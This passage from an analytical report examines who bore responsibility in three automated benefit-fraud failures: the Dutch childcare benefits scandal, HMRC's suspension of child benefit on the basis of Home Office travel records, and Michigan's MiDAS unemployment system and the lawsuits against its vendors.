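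In 2014 the tax service proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, supported the idea and offered to discuss it with Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for Social Affairs, if their officials could not agree. Asscher's officials opposed the change. Wiebes's officials did not raise it with him again, he gave it no further thought, and nobody put a proposal to Asscher. Asscher had referred members of parliament to Finance that September when they asked him about parents with large debts. From 2014 to 2018 Social Affairs prepared a new system for funding childcare, which it then dropped. During those years it did nothing for parents already in debt.

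The tax service and the court also reinforced each other. The service adopted a reading of the law that its own adviser considered only arguable and asked the court to confirm it. After the court did, the service treated the reading as binding. Experts disagreed about whether the service still had a choice. Marseille thought the court would have accepted a milder policy at any time before the first rulings and probably after them. Professor Zijlstra, who studied the case law for the 2020 inquiry, considered this conceivable but unlikely. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the service should have reconsidered first, because the National Ombudsman had sent its warnings to the government, not the courts.

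The Council of State's advice on legislation was better than its judges' rulings. It recommended the hardship clause in 2004. In 2013, after the Bulgarian fraud, it warned that a new anti-fraud law would weaken claimants' access to justice and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Both chambers passed the law unanimously within six months, and Bouwmeester found that most members who spoke wanted it to be stricter. Meanwhile, the Council's judicial division overruled lower courts that were more lenient about repayments. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the law had allowed the tax service to reclaim a proportionate amount.

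Most of those involved later explained their conduct by pointing to someone else.

| Party | Its part | What it said about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Passed the benefits law without a hardship clause and demanded tougher action on fraud | Its 2020 inquiry blamed the government for incomplete, inaccurate and late information |
| Ministry of Social Affairs | Wrote the rules and did not support changing them in 2015 | Asscher referred MPs to Finance, and said later that officials had not sounded the alarm |
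| State secretaries at Finance | Oversaw the tax service and let full recovery continue | Weekers and Wiebes said that a "layer of loam" in the service had kept information from them |
| Tax service | Chose full recovery and stopped payments to whole groups of parents | Officials said that they had raised the problem with Social Affairs, which had no plans to change the law |
| Judges at the Council of State | Upheld full recovery until October 2019 | Their chairman said that the tax service had misdescribed its repayment plans and that the law was unclear |

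The chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, told the 2023 hearings that the tax service had always assured the court it would arrange affordable repayments, NL Times reported. His point about the law is harder to accept, because he also said it had been "clear to everyone" since 2006 that the rules were mandatory. He admitted that the judges should have asked more probing questions, and regretted that the Council had not taken up the concerns Rotterdam judges raised in 2014.

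### What the two inquiries found

The first inquiry had less than six months, from July to December 2020, to find out what ministers and the most senior officials had known. Its terms of reference excluded junior officials, the blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles, so it relied on the Data Protection Authority's work for its account of the model. It concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. It considered the explanation that responsibility had been spread over several ministries, but refused to accept this as an excuse. It found that none of the country's leading politicians and officials had taken responsibility for the whole affair.

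This is close to a definition of diffused responsibility, but the committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice*, also lists ten points at which ministers or senior officials could have acted differently, usually with the date and the body concerned. Thompson had criticised the American commission on the 2001 attacks for failing to do this. The list includes the tax service's choice in 2009 and its managers' decision in March 2017 to reject internal advice to compensate the CAF 11 parents.

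The ministers genuinely did not know about some of the problems, and they missed others because they did not ask. The Ombudsman found in August 2017 that the tax service had treated the CAF 11 families unfairly. A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He called that answer idiotic when the inquiry questioned him. His successor, Menno Snel, assumed CAF 11 was an isolated case and did not ask whether there were others. By the summer of 2019 Snel knew that there were, but he let forced collection continue until parliament insisted in November that he suspend it.

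The second inquiry, which held 40 public hearings in 2023, looked for the causes. It put more of the blame on parliament, whose members had passed bad laws, failed to fix them and, along with journalists, driven the demand for toughness. It also criticised the practice of making anti-fraud work pay for itself. In 2013 the Ministry of Finance had given the benefits department €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered this sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. Like the savings the Australian government expected from Robodebt, the target gave officials a reason to keep finding overpayments. The committee warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow" and recommended moving the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary and eventually abolishing the benefits system.

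Bouwmeester points out that parliament and the courts eventually stopped the practice. A few MPs kept asking questions, and the 2019 rulings removed the legal basis for full recovery. Bouwmeester's study focuses on these outside controls and largely leaves aside the inner workings of the tax service, so it is better at explaining why the policy lasted than why officials adopted it.

After the scandal, the government gave the Data Protection Authority the additional job of overseeing algorithms. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe found in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* that, at the time of their study, the authority had no formal powers of its own in this role and had to work through other regulators, in a field where several agencies exchange data automatically.

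### Whether people or machines made the decisions

National Ombudsman Reinier van Zutphen objected at the 2023 hearings to any suggestion that a computer was to blame. "They were not automated decisions," he said, arguing that someone had made each one deliberately.

The evidence mostly supports him. Officials chose full recovery in 2009, two years before the service had a computer system that could check claims at scale. They also stopped payments to whole groups and decided who had been malicious. The CAF 11 parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used, and no model was needed for that. Bouwmeester overstates the model's role in writing that the service wrongly treated some 26,000 people as frauds under a policy based on a risk-detection algorithm. The 2020 inquiry describes the model as a way of selecting claims for manual checks and does not say how many of the victims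 it selected.

The selection still mattered, because any error found in a check could cost a family its benefit for the year. Suppose two families have each forgotten the same signature. The model gives one a higher score because of the applicant's nationality, so an official examines its file and reclaims €10,000. The other family keeps its money because nobody checks its file. The official has followed the rules and may never learn why the file was selected. The discrimination lies in someone's much earlier choice of nationality as an indicator. Van Zutphen's point therefore also applies to the model, though the person responsible is not the one who signed the letter.

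Unlike Robodebt, which removed the compliance officers who used to look for better evidence, the Dutch service kept its caseworkers, but they gave parents little protection. CAF's weekly reports show that the caseworkers thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. The officials who handled objections were not independent of those who made the original decisions, and they often took a very long time to reply. Requiring a human to review a model's output would not have helped these families much, because the caseworkers started from the same suspicion and had no hardship clause to apply.

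### Resignations, fines and criminal complaints

Snel resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet, led by Mark Rutte, resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the first inquiry reported. Rutte's party won the election that March, and he led the next cabinet. Resignation is the heaviest political sanction a government can face, but it had little lasting effect on Rutte. Thompson had complained about ministers who "take responsibility" in this way.

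The Data Protection Authority fined the tax service €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the FSV register. Both fines came out of public funds.

Criminal law has achieved less. In 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported its own tax service to prosecutors, who decided in January 2021 not to open an investigation. A separate complaint concerned a March 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote that the service had acted unlawfully in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. Her managers rejected the advice, and it did not reach Wiebes.

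Two top officials, one from the tax service and one from the ministry, testified in 2020 that they had not known of the memo or could not recall reading it. Journalists then found that both had attended a meeting in June 2019 where it was discussed. After that meeting, junior officials suggested keeping the memo out of the files, where a parliamentary question might have brought it to light, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021). State investigators opened a perjury inquiry. By December 2022, prosecutors had neither decided whether to charge anyone nor named any suspects, according to NL Times' *Officials in childcare benefits scandal investigated for lying to Parliament committee*.

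In April 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry, disclosed that the tax service had rediscovered a closed "data vault" with tens of millions of unsorted files. Nobody had searched it for either inquiry, so both reached their findings about who knew what without a large part of the archive. A second letter in July, *Datakluis* (2026), confirmed that the vault held files the second inquiry should have received, and announced an external commission. In September opposition parties called for a criminal investigation. State secretary Eelco Eerenberg refused to report his own officials while it was unclear whether anyone had withheld the files deliberately, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026).

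### Compensation and the number of victims

The estimated number of victims has kept changing. The Ombudsman's 2017 report covered 232 families. When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims more widely, it expected several thousand. By October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget was approaching €12 billion.

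In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments and internal emails and memos. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the dispute is about "stop letters", which told parents that the service was ending their benefit and gave them a chance to respond. The government counted parents who had received no such letter as victims of bias and paid them at least €30,000. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received one. State secretaries knew of the records that could show this but did not let claim assessors use them. In 2026 government auditors confirmed that the records existed and were accurate.

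The ministry did not explicitly deny the story. It replied that nobody could say how many parents had been wrongly compensated without reassessing every file, and that it had given parents the benefit of the doubt because it believed the letter records were incomplete. This reply has some merit, because a letter on file proves only that a parent had a chance to answer, not how the service treated the answer. But the auditors' finding makes the refusal to look much harder to defend. NRC's sources attributed that refusal to fear of being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

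If NRC's figure is right, at most 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. That is close to the estimated 26,000 people the service had wrongly labelled as frauds, though the two figures count different things. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that the government will not ask for any money back and has no plan to work out how much it overpaid. Parents recognised by mistake can still claim further damages. The same report found that the mistaken payments had delayed help for the real victims.

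Palmen, whose advice the tax service rejected in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation and wants to finish by the end of 2027. Most parents who claim further damages choose to go through an independent foundation. In September 2026 the foundation was settling about 300 cases a month and would have to settle at least 675 to meet her deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, and some parents are already claiming penalties from the government for missing its deadlines.

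## British child benefit: payments stopped on another department's travel records

Like the Dutch tax service, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped benefits before asking questions. Between August and October 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 families because travel records from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders and immigration, suggested they had moved abroad. Most of them still lived in Britain. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament.

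### What the travel records left out

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. After a birth, HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without reporting the move can keep receiving money for years. HMRC had no reliable way to find such parents, and in 2021 it began talks with the Home Office about using travel data.

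The data are mainly Advance Passenger Information, which airlines and other carriers must send to the Home Office before a journey. Someone who cancels late or misses the plane still appears in the data. The Home Office does not collect border-control data on people leaving the country, and the systems it used for sharing data did not hold its border-control data on arrivals. The matching also covered only flights at first, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

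Northern Ireland has an open land border with the Republic of Ireland, so a family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home without appearing in the Home Office's arrivals records. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, later told parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and found 744 of the claimants eligible.

The Detail, a news site, exposed the problem together with the Guardian. Its article *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes other cases. One woman had missed her flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Another had turned back at the departure gate when her child had an epileptic seizure. For some families the Home Office had no record of a return, and neither department has fully explained why.

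### The pilot and the rollout

The Digital Economy Act 2017, which gave HMRC its legal basis for the exchange, requires departments to test such schemes first. In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office returned the details of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records, for signs that these claimants were still working in Britain. They dropped 527 cases on this evidence. In the other 3,656 cases, HMRC suspended the benefit and asked for proof of residence.

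HMRC found 61 per cent of those 3,656 claims ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments first. But the other 1,411 families (39 per cent) were entitled to the payments they had lost.

Three things changed before the rollout in August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It also began sending people who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions. The Home Office's matching now looked for absences over the previous five years instead of the last 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began.

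The National Audit Office compared the results by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible in an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
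| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Dropping the early payroll check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had run the check first, 5,327 families would have kept their payments, but another 8,829 eligible families would still have lost theirs. Even among the claims that remained after the check, the ineligible share fell from 61 per cent in the pilot to 49 per cent in the rollout.

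HMRC attributes the lower rate to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agreed that this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some families counted as eligible may not have been. Conversely, some parents counted as ineligible may have been entitled, because HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply to its letter. The longer search period also created false matches, since a parent could come under suspicion for an absence that ended before the child was born.

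HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, while the benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so most of the saving seems to be future payments that HMRC believes it would otherwise have made. Before it had to repair the scheme, HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent. It has not yet published the revised costs.

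### Why the counts of wrongly suspended families differ

Published figures for families who wrongly lost their payments range from about 8,000 to 17,000. They differ in date and in which families they include, and HMRC later corrected the highest one.

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that at least 71 per cent of the suspensions had been wrong. In March it lowered this to about 60 per cent after finding that it had underestimated how many claims were ineligible, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The lowest figure, from the National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, appears to leave out everyone whom the payroll check cleared, even though they had also lost their payments.

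| Date of count | Families | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | More than 17,000 | HMRC's count of eligible families, which it later corrected |
| March 2026 | About 13,700 | HMRC's corrected count, with about 500 cases open |
| April 2026 | 8,829 | Families found eligible in an enquiry, without those cleared by the payroll check |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | Both groups together |
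| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | HMRC's latest count, including decisions it changed on review |

The July figure is the best guide to how many families had their payments wrongly suspended by HMRC. It is about 60 per cent of the total. About 9,300 other families were found ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open.

### Who was in charge

HMRC decided whose payments to stop, but no single person there was in charge of the scheme. Its internal auditors found in December 2025 that HMRC had no committee to approve major changes and had not appointed a Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for a government programme. HMRC therefore lacked the named overseer that Thompson recommends. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. HMRC told the National Audit Office that these staff had "felt empowered"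 to do so.

HMRC had recognised in its data protection assessment that travel data might wrongly suggest a family had emigrated, but it called the risk "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. It rated the possible harm as minimal and relied on appeals to correct mistakes. HMRC did not consult Advice NI, a Northern Irish advice charity it funds, which could have warned it about Dublin airport.

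A review board outside HMRC, led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, examined the data exchange. The Cabinet Office's *Collated DEA Review Board Minutes* (2025) show that in November 2023 members asked about secure transfer, possible sharing with the welfare department and the relevance of a traveller's destination. The minutes record no question about whether the data were accurate. In June 2025 HMRC asked the board to approve the full scheme based on the pilot, without mentioning that it planned to drop the early payroll check. The board recommended approval. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter that came after the data sharing, and the rules did not clearly require it to report changes made after a pilot. The board told the auditors that it would still have expected HMRC to report a major change.

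In mid-November 2025, after HMRC had begun to apologise to families, it sent the Cabinet Office a report stating that the exchange "continues to work as expected and agreed". In the report, which The Detail obtained under freedom of information law, HMRC still expected to find about 64 per cent of cases ineligible. By then it had cleared about 10,800 of the 23,794 families, or 45 per cent, going by the audit figures. That left at most 55 per cent who could be ineligible, so the forecast could be met only if HMRC left the families cleared by the payroll check out of the calculation.

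The first half of HMRC's statement was true in a narrow sense. The Home Office had sent the matches it had agreed to, and even the unplanned five-year search was consistent with the agreement. But the agreement covered the exchange of files, and people can still draw wrong conclusions from files that were exchanged correctly.

### What the Home Office owed to the families

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office so that it knows who intends to cross the border. An unused booking does little damage when the details are used for that purpose, but a family can lose its child benefit when another department treats the booking as evidence of emigration. This raises the question of whether a data provider that agrees to the second use has any obligation to the people affected.

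The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC understood this and so included a payroll check in the pilot. It then removed the check, which it was not required to tell the Home Office. On these facts, most of the responsibility lies with HMRC, because it knew the evidence was weak and chose to stop payments before asking questions.

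The written agreement required little more of the Home Office. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which the two departments signed in June 2025, was not legally binding. It required both to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the data were accurate and up to date. It described the travel records as showing people "who have left the UK and may not have returned", and the published version, from which HMRC removed some passages, does not mention unused bookings. Its list of the Home Office's duties deals mainly with security, storage and access. The accuracy clause would not have caught the problem anyway, because a record of a booked flight is accurate as a record of a booking and misleads only when someone reads it as proof of departure.

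However, the Home Office's own staff compared the claimants with the travel records and returned the names of people who appeared to have left. HMRC therefore received inferences about where people lived, drawn from bookings, that it could not easily check. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to parliament, the minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) confirmed that HMRC had not directly accessed the Home Office's passenger name records. The accountability horizon ran between the two departments because HMRC could not see the travel records behind a match and the Home Office did not have to know what HMRC did with it.

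The Home Office therefore owed the families more than a general warning. It could have included ferry and rail journeys from the start, since carriers were already sending it that data, and flagged the Irish routes on which a missing record of a return journey meant very little. Most importantly, it could have supplied the matches only on condition that HMRC also checked a second source of evidence. HMRC would then have needed the Home Office's consent to drop the payroll check.

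The main objection is that such conditions would make departments even slower to share data that can prevent losses. The National Audit Office notes that departments already find sharing difficult and can take years to negotiate agreements. But HMRC and the Home Office had spent about two years finding a legal basis for the exchange, and a condition that HMRC already met in the pilot would have added little to that work.

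Nobody has made the Home Office answer this question in public. The auditors examined how HMRC dealt with the limits of the travel data, but did not assess the quality of the data. HMRC issued the apologies and paid the compensation. As in Robodebt, where the Australian tax office supplied the data, the organisation that supplied the data has received much less scrutiny than the one that used them.

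### How HMRC corrected the scheme

HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October 2025, as calls from claimants increased and journalists began to report on it. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

HMRC then trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler payroll check. They had finished it by mid-November, restoring payments to 5,327 families. HMRC thus needed only a few weeks to overcome the obstacle that had led it to drop the early check. HMRC also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave them four more weeks to send evidence. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent of the cases in which the family proved eligible, leaving roughly 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. HMRC backdated the payments, but by April 2026 it had paid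 only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. The matching includes sea and rail journeys, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic. Marks reported that almost half of the about 650 new cases closed by late July were ineligible. That is close to the 49 per cent found in the first rollout, excluding families cleared by the payroll check, though most of the new cases were still open. The travel data may still be wrong about roughly half the people who receive letters, but eligible families who reply in time no longer lose their payments.

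Marks expects the scheme to save less than HMRC first forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period, with a safeguard against matches from before a family began to claim.

Parliament responded quickly at first. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025 and questioned Marks in January, when its chair, Meg Hillier, spoke of "an egregious error", according to GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further inquiry and invited evidence until 3 July, but no findings have come to light. HMRC has accepted all the audit's recommendations, which is the clearest outcome so far, and has set up a director-led group to oversee the work. The review board now asks departments every year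 whether they have changed an approved scheme.

### Why it ended sooner than Robodebt

HMRC stopped opening cases after three months, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years, but the official safeguards contributed little to this earlier stop. HMRC had planned weekly meetings at which it could halt the scheme if something went wrong, but claimants and the press exposed the problem. According to Simons (2026), in *Home Office and Revenue and Customs*, even the data protection regulator's observer on the review board raised the matter only in October 2025, in response to a news article.

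Publicity alone does not explain the difference, because the Australian press had also exposed Robodebt within 18 months. One difference is that the British victims could more easily show that the government was wrong. Parents knew whether they lived in Britain, and HMRC's own payroll records supported thousands of their claims as soon as its staff checked. Robodebt's claimants needed old payslips to rebut the tax records.

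HMRC also had less to lose by admitting the mistake, because it had a legal basis for using the travel data and could continue using it after restoring the check and changing the letters. The Australian departments could not repair Robodebt this way because its savings depended on the unlawful averaging.

The three months exclude the 2024 pilot, in which HMRC wrongly suspended payments to 1,411 families. HMRC presented those results to the review board as a success.

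## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: suing the agency and its vendors

In Michigan, the dispute over blame also involved private companies, whereas in the Australian, Dutch and British cases it was mostly between public bodies. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired three companies to help plan, build and equip a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made findings of fraud automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. People the agency had accused sued the companies, but after almost seven years the case ended in two small settlements, and no court decided whether a vendor was liable.

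### How silence became fraud

An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and the wages on record. The wage records contained only quarterly totals, so MiDAS divided each total by 13 weeks, a form of income averaging also used in Robodebt. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

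MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which Judge Alice Batchelder described in a partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The form never used the word "fraud". It first asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored a "No". It then asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which said that the claimant had qualified for them. "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, as did two answers about someone else having filed or reported for the claimant. Four answers led to a finding of overpayment by mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

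Failing to answer also counted as fraud. Claimants had 10 days to reply, or 14 if they dealt with the agency on paper, according to federal judge David Lawson's December 2020 ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* (Eastern District of Michigan). The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from missing replies.

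Many people never saw the questions. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often contacted people who had stopped claiming long before, some of whom had moved. Others received an email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up. State auditors found that the agency had not answered more than 90 per cent of the calls to the number on its notices.

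If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for the money and could have the person's tax refunds seized. The agency could then take part of their wages. The penalty was usually four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1 per cent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, did not answer the questionnaire. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

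The best-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically, of which about 20,900 involved no fraud. The courts attribute this review to Michigan's Auditor General, but *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) attributes it to the agency. Batchelder noted that the figure had since come into question. In a broader count in August 2017, according to a news report that Gilman cites, Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases, or 70 per cent, and promised $21 million in refunds. This implies a total of about 63,000 cases, close to the 67,740 fraud findings that the state's evidence in court linked at least partly to MiDAS. A reversal withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the person might still have received too much by mistake.

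The agency had also given up much of its ability to notice errors. Gilman writes that when it adopted the $47 million system, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. The penalties it collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year.

### What the agency ordered and what the vendors supplied

| Organisation | Start of contract | Its part in the system |
|---|---|---|
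| CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy | 2010 | Reviewed the agency's fraud work, helped to write the tender for MiDAS and managed the project |
| FAST Enterprises, a software company | 2011 | Adapted its commercial software, coded the agency's rules, built templates for letters and trained staff |
| SAS Institute, a software company | 2012 | Agreed to supply fraud detection software that analysed state data and passed the results to MiDAS |
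| Unemployment Insurance Agency | None | Set policy, wrote the decision rules, approved the forms and collected the money |

FAST and CSG argued that they had built and managed what the state ordered, and that the agency was solely responsible because the companies had not decided anyone's claim or approved any policy. Much of the evidence supports them. Clayton Tierney, the official who led the project, testified that the agency alone controlled the decision rules, which it called logic trees. The agency had also adopted the policy of treating silence as fraud before it began working with FAST.

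CSG's record is more mixed. It recommended averaging earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. But CSG also advised mentioning fraud in the questionnaire's title and having an examiner review each of the software's recommended decisions. The agency took the advice on averaging but rejected both safeguards. However, the tender CSG helped write required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

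Nobody clearly had the job of checking that the whole process was lawful. FAST had promised its letter templates would meet state and federal rules on delivery. CSG's chief executive said legal compliance was the state's responsibility. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had not reviewed the legality of averaging or of certain forms. He also said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud, but the record does not show whether he told Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, or her predecessor.

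The accountability horizon does not explain this gap, because vendor staff could see who else was involved and ask what the others were doing. They worked in mixed teams with state employees, used state email addresses and reported informally to Tierney.

### How a private company came to answer a constitutional claim

Cahoo and four other claimants sued the three vendors, some of the vendors' staff and seven agency employees in March 2017. They could not seek damages from Michigan itself in federal court because of sovereign immunity, which protects states from such suits. The plaintiffs in an earlier federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had therefore sought only to change the agency's future conduct. The agency settled that case by agreeing to suspend collection and review its automatic findings.

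The vendors tried to use the state's immunity to protect themselves, arguing that the case could not go ahead without the state, which had signed their contracts and controlled the system. The Eastern District of Michigan's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* rejected this argument because agency employees were already defendants and had every reason to defend the system, and the claimants wanted only compensation for past harm.

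The main claim that survived was that the defendants had taken people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. It relied on Section 1983, a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who violates constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. The claimants had to show that the state and the vendors were so closely entwined in the disputed conduct that the law should treat the vendors as part of the state. A company does not meet that test merely because it depends on government contracts for its income.

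In the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), Lawson relied on the shared teams and email addresses, and on Tierney's supervision, to hold that both FAST and CSG could be sued. On this reasoning, a vendor that sold the same software from a distance and left the agency to configure it would have been harder to sue.

The vendors also challenged the claimants' standing to sue. Standing requires a real injury that is "fairly traceable" to the defendant and that a court could remedy. FAST and CSG called automatic decision-making a "myth" and argued that human examiners had handled most of the claimants' cases. Agency employees had indeed opened several of the files, and in Michelle Davison's case their names appeared beside all but one of the relevant entries. Lawson held that this made no difference, because the staff had to apply the same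 logic trees as the software, and these required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant did not reply. He added that the claimants had also complained about poor notice, which could injure them whether a person or the software made the decision.

The injury was fairly easy to trace to FAST, which had built the system. CSG was a closer case. Advising someone who then freely chooses to cause harm does not meet the test, but actively taking part does. Lawson found that CSG had actively taken part by managing the project and monitoring the system's performance.

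Liability requires proof of causation, which is harder to show than traceability. In the Eastern District of Michigan's March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Lawson asked whether the harm would have happened without each vendor and whether the agency's wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of that vendor's work. Because the vendors had asked for the claims to be dismissed before trial, the claimants needed only enough evidence for a jury to find in their favour.

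Lawson thought the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG, and that it was natural for officials to follow advice they had paid for. He found FAST's arguments stronger because the company might have had very little say over policy. But witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had helped word the forms, which was a question for a jury.

It was therefore easier to connect the injury to the vendor that built the system, and the agency's choices to the vendor that gave the advice. If the law had tested for only one of these connections, one of the two companies would have had a much better chance of escaping the lawsuit.

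FAST also argued that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that following orders did not by itself excuse a company, because the good-faith defence protects people who rely on a law that courts later strike down. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and a computer program was not a representative.

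### What the claimants could not show

The claimants said that the forms were unfairly worded and that they had never received them. FAST argued that the wording could not have harmed claimants who had never read it. Lawson let the claim about the wording continue because login records suggested that people had opened the accounts around the relevant dates. Someone had checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud. But these records also weakened the complaint about delivery, because they suggested that the claimants had seen the forms.

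A fifth claimant, Hyon Pak, lost on this point because he had fair warning regardless of any defects in MiDAS. He had received and answered an older questionnaire that explained the accusation properly, and someone had opened his online account on the day the agency posted its findings.

The same problem prevented the claimants from suing on behalf of everyone the agency had accused. Lawson refused to certify a class action in December 2020, partly because the court would have had to determine whether each person had received notice. The system had issued tens of thousands of findings, but the case against it now depended on a few people whose histories complicated their claims. Cole and another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies, although Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake. Cahoo had left her claim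 out of her bankruptcy papers, so it belonged to her bankruptcy trustee, and she would lose it unless the trustee gave it back before trial.

Responsibility inside the agency was just as hard to assign. Debra Singleton ran a unit that collected overpayments, but she had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collection. When people rang to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number, which seems to fit Davies's idea of an accountability sink. Doris Mitchell's unit assembled files so that the state's lawyers could oppose claimants' bankruptcies, but it had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. Lawson dismissed the claims against both women and a third manager because none of them had authorised or knowingly accepted the unlawful policies or forms.

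That left Moffett-Massey and Geskey, who claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already made clear. The claim failed at first. In January 2019 the appeals court held that "every reasonable agency employee" should have known that penalising people without adequate notice was wrong, as WNMU-FM's *State loses key ruling in lawsuit over bogus jobless fraud* (2019) reported. At that stage the court had to assume the claimants' account was true, including their allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits at once.

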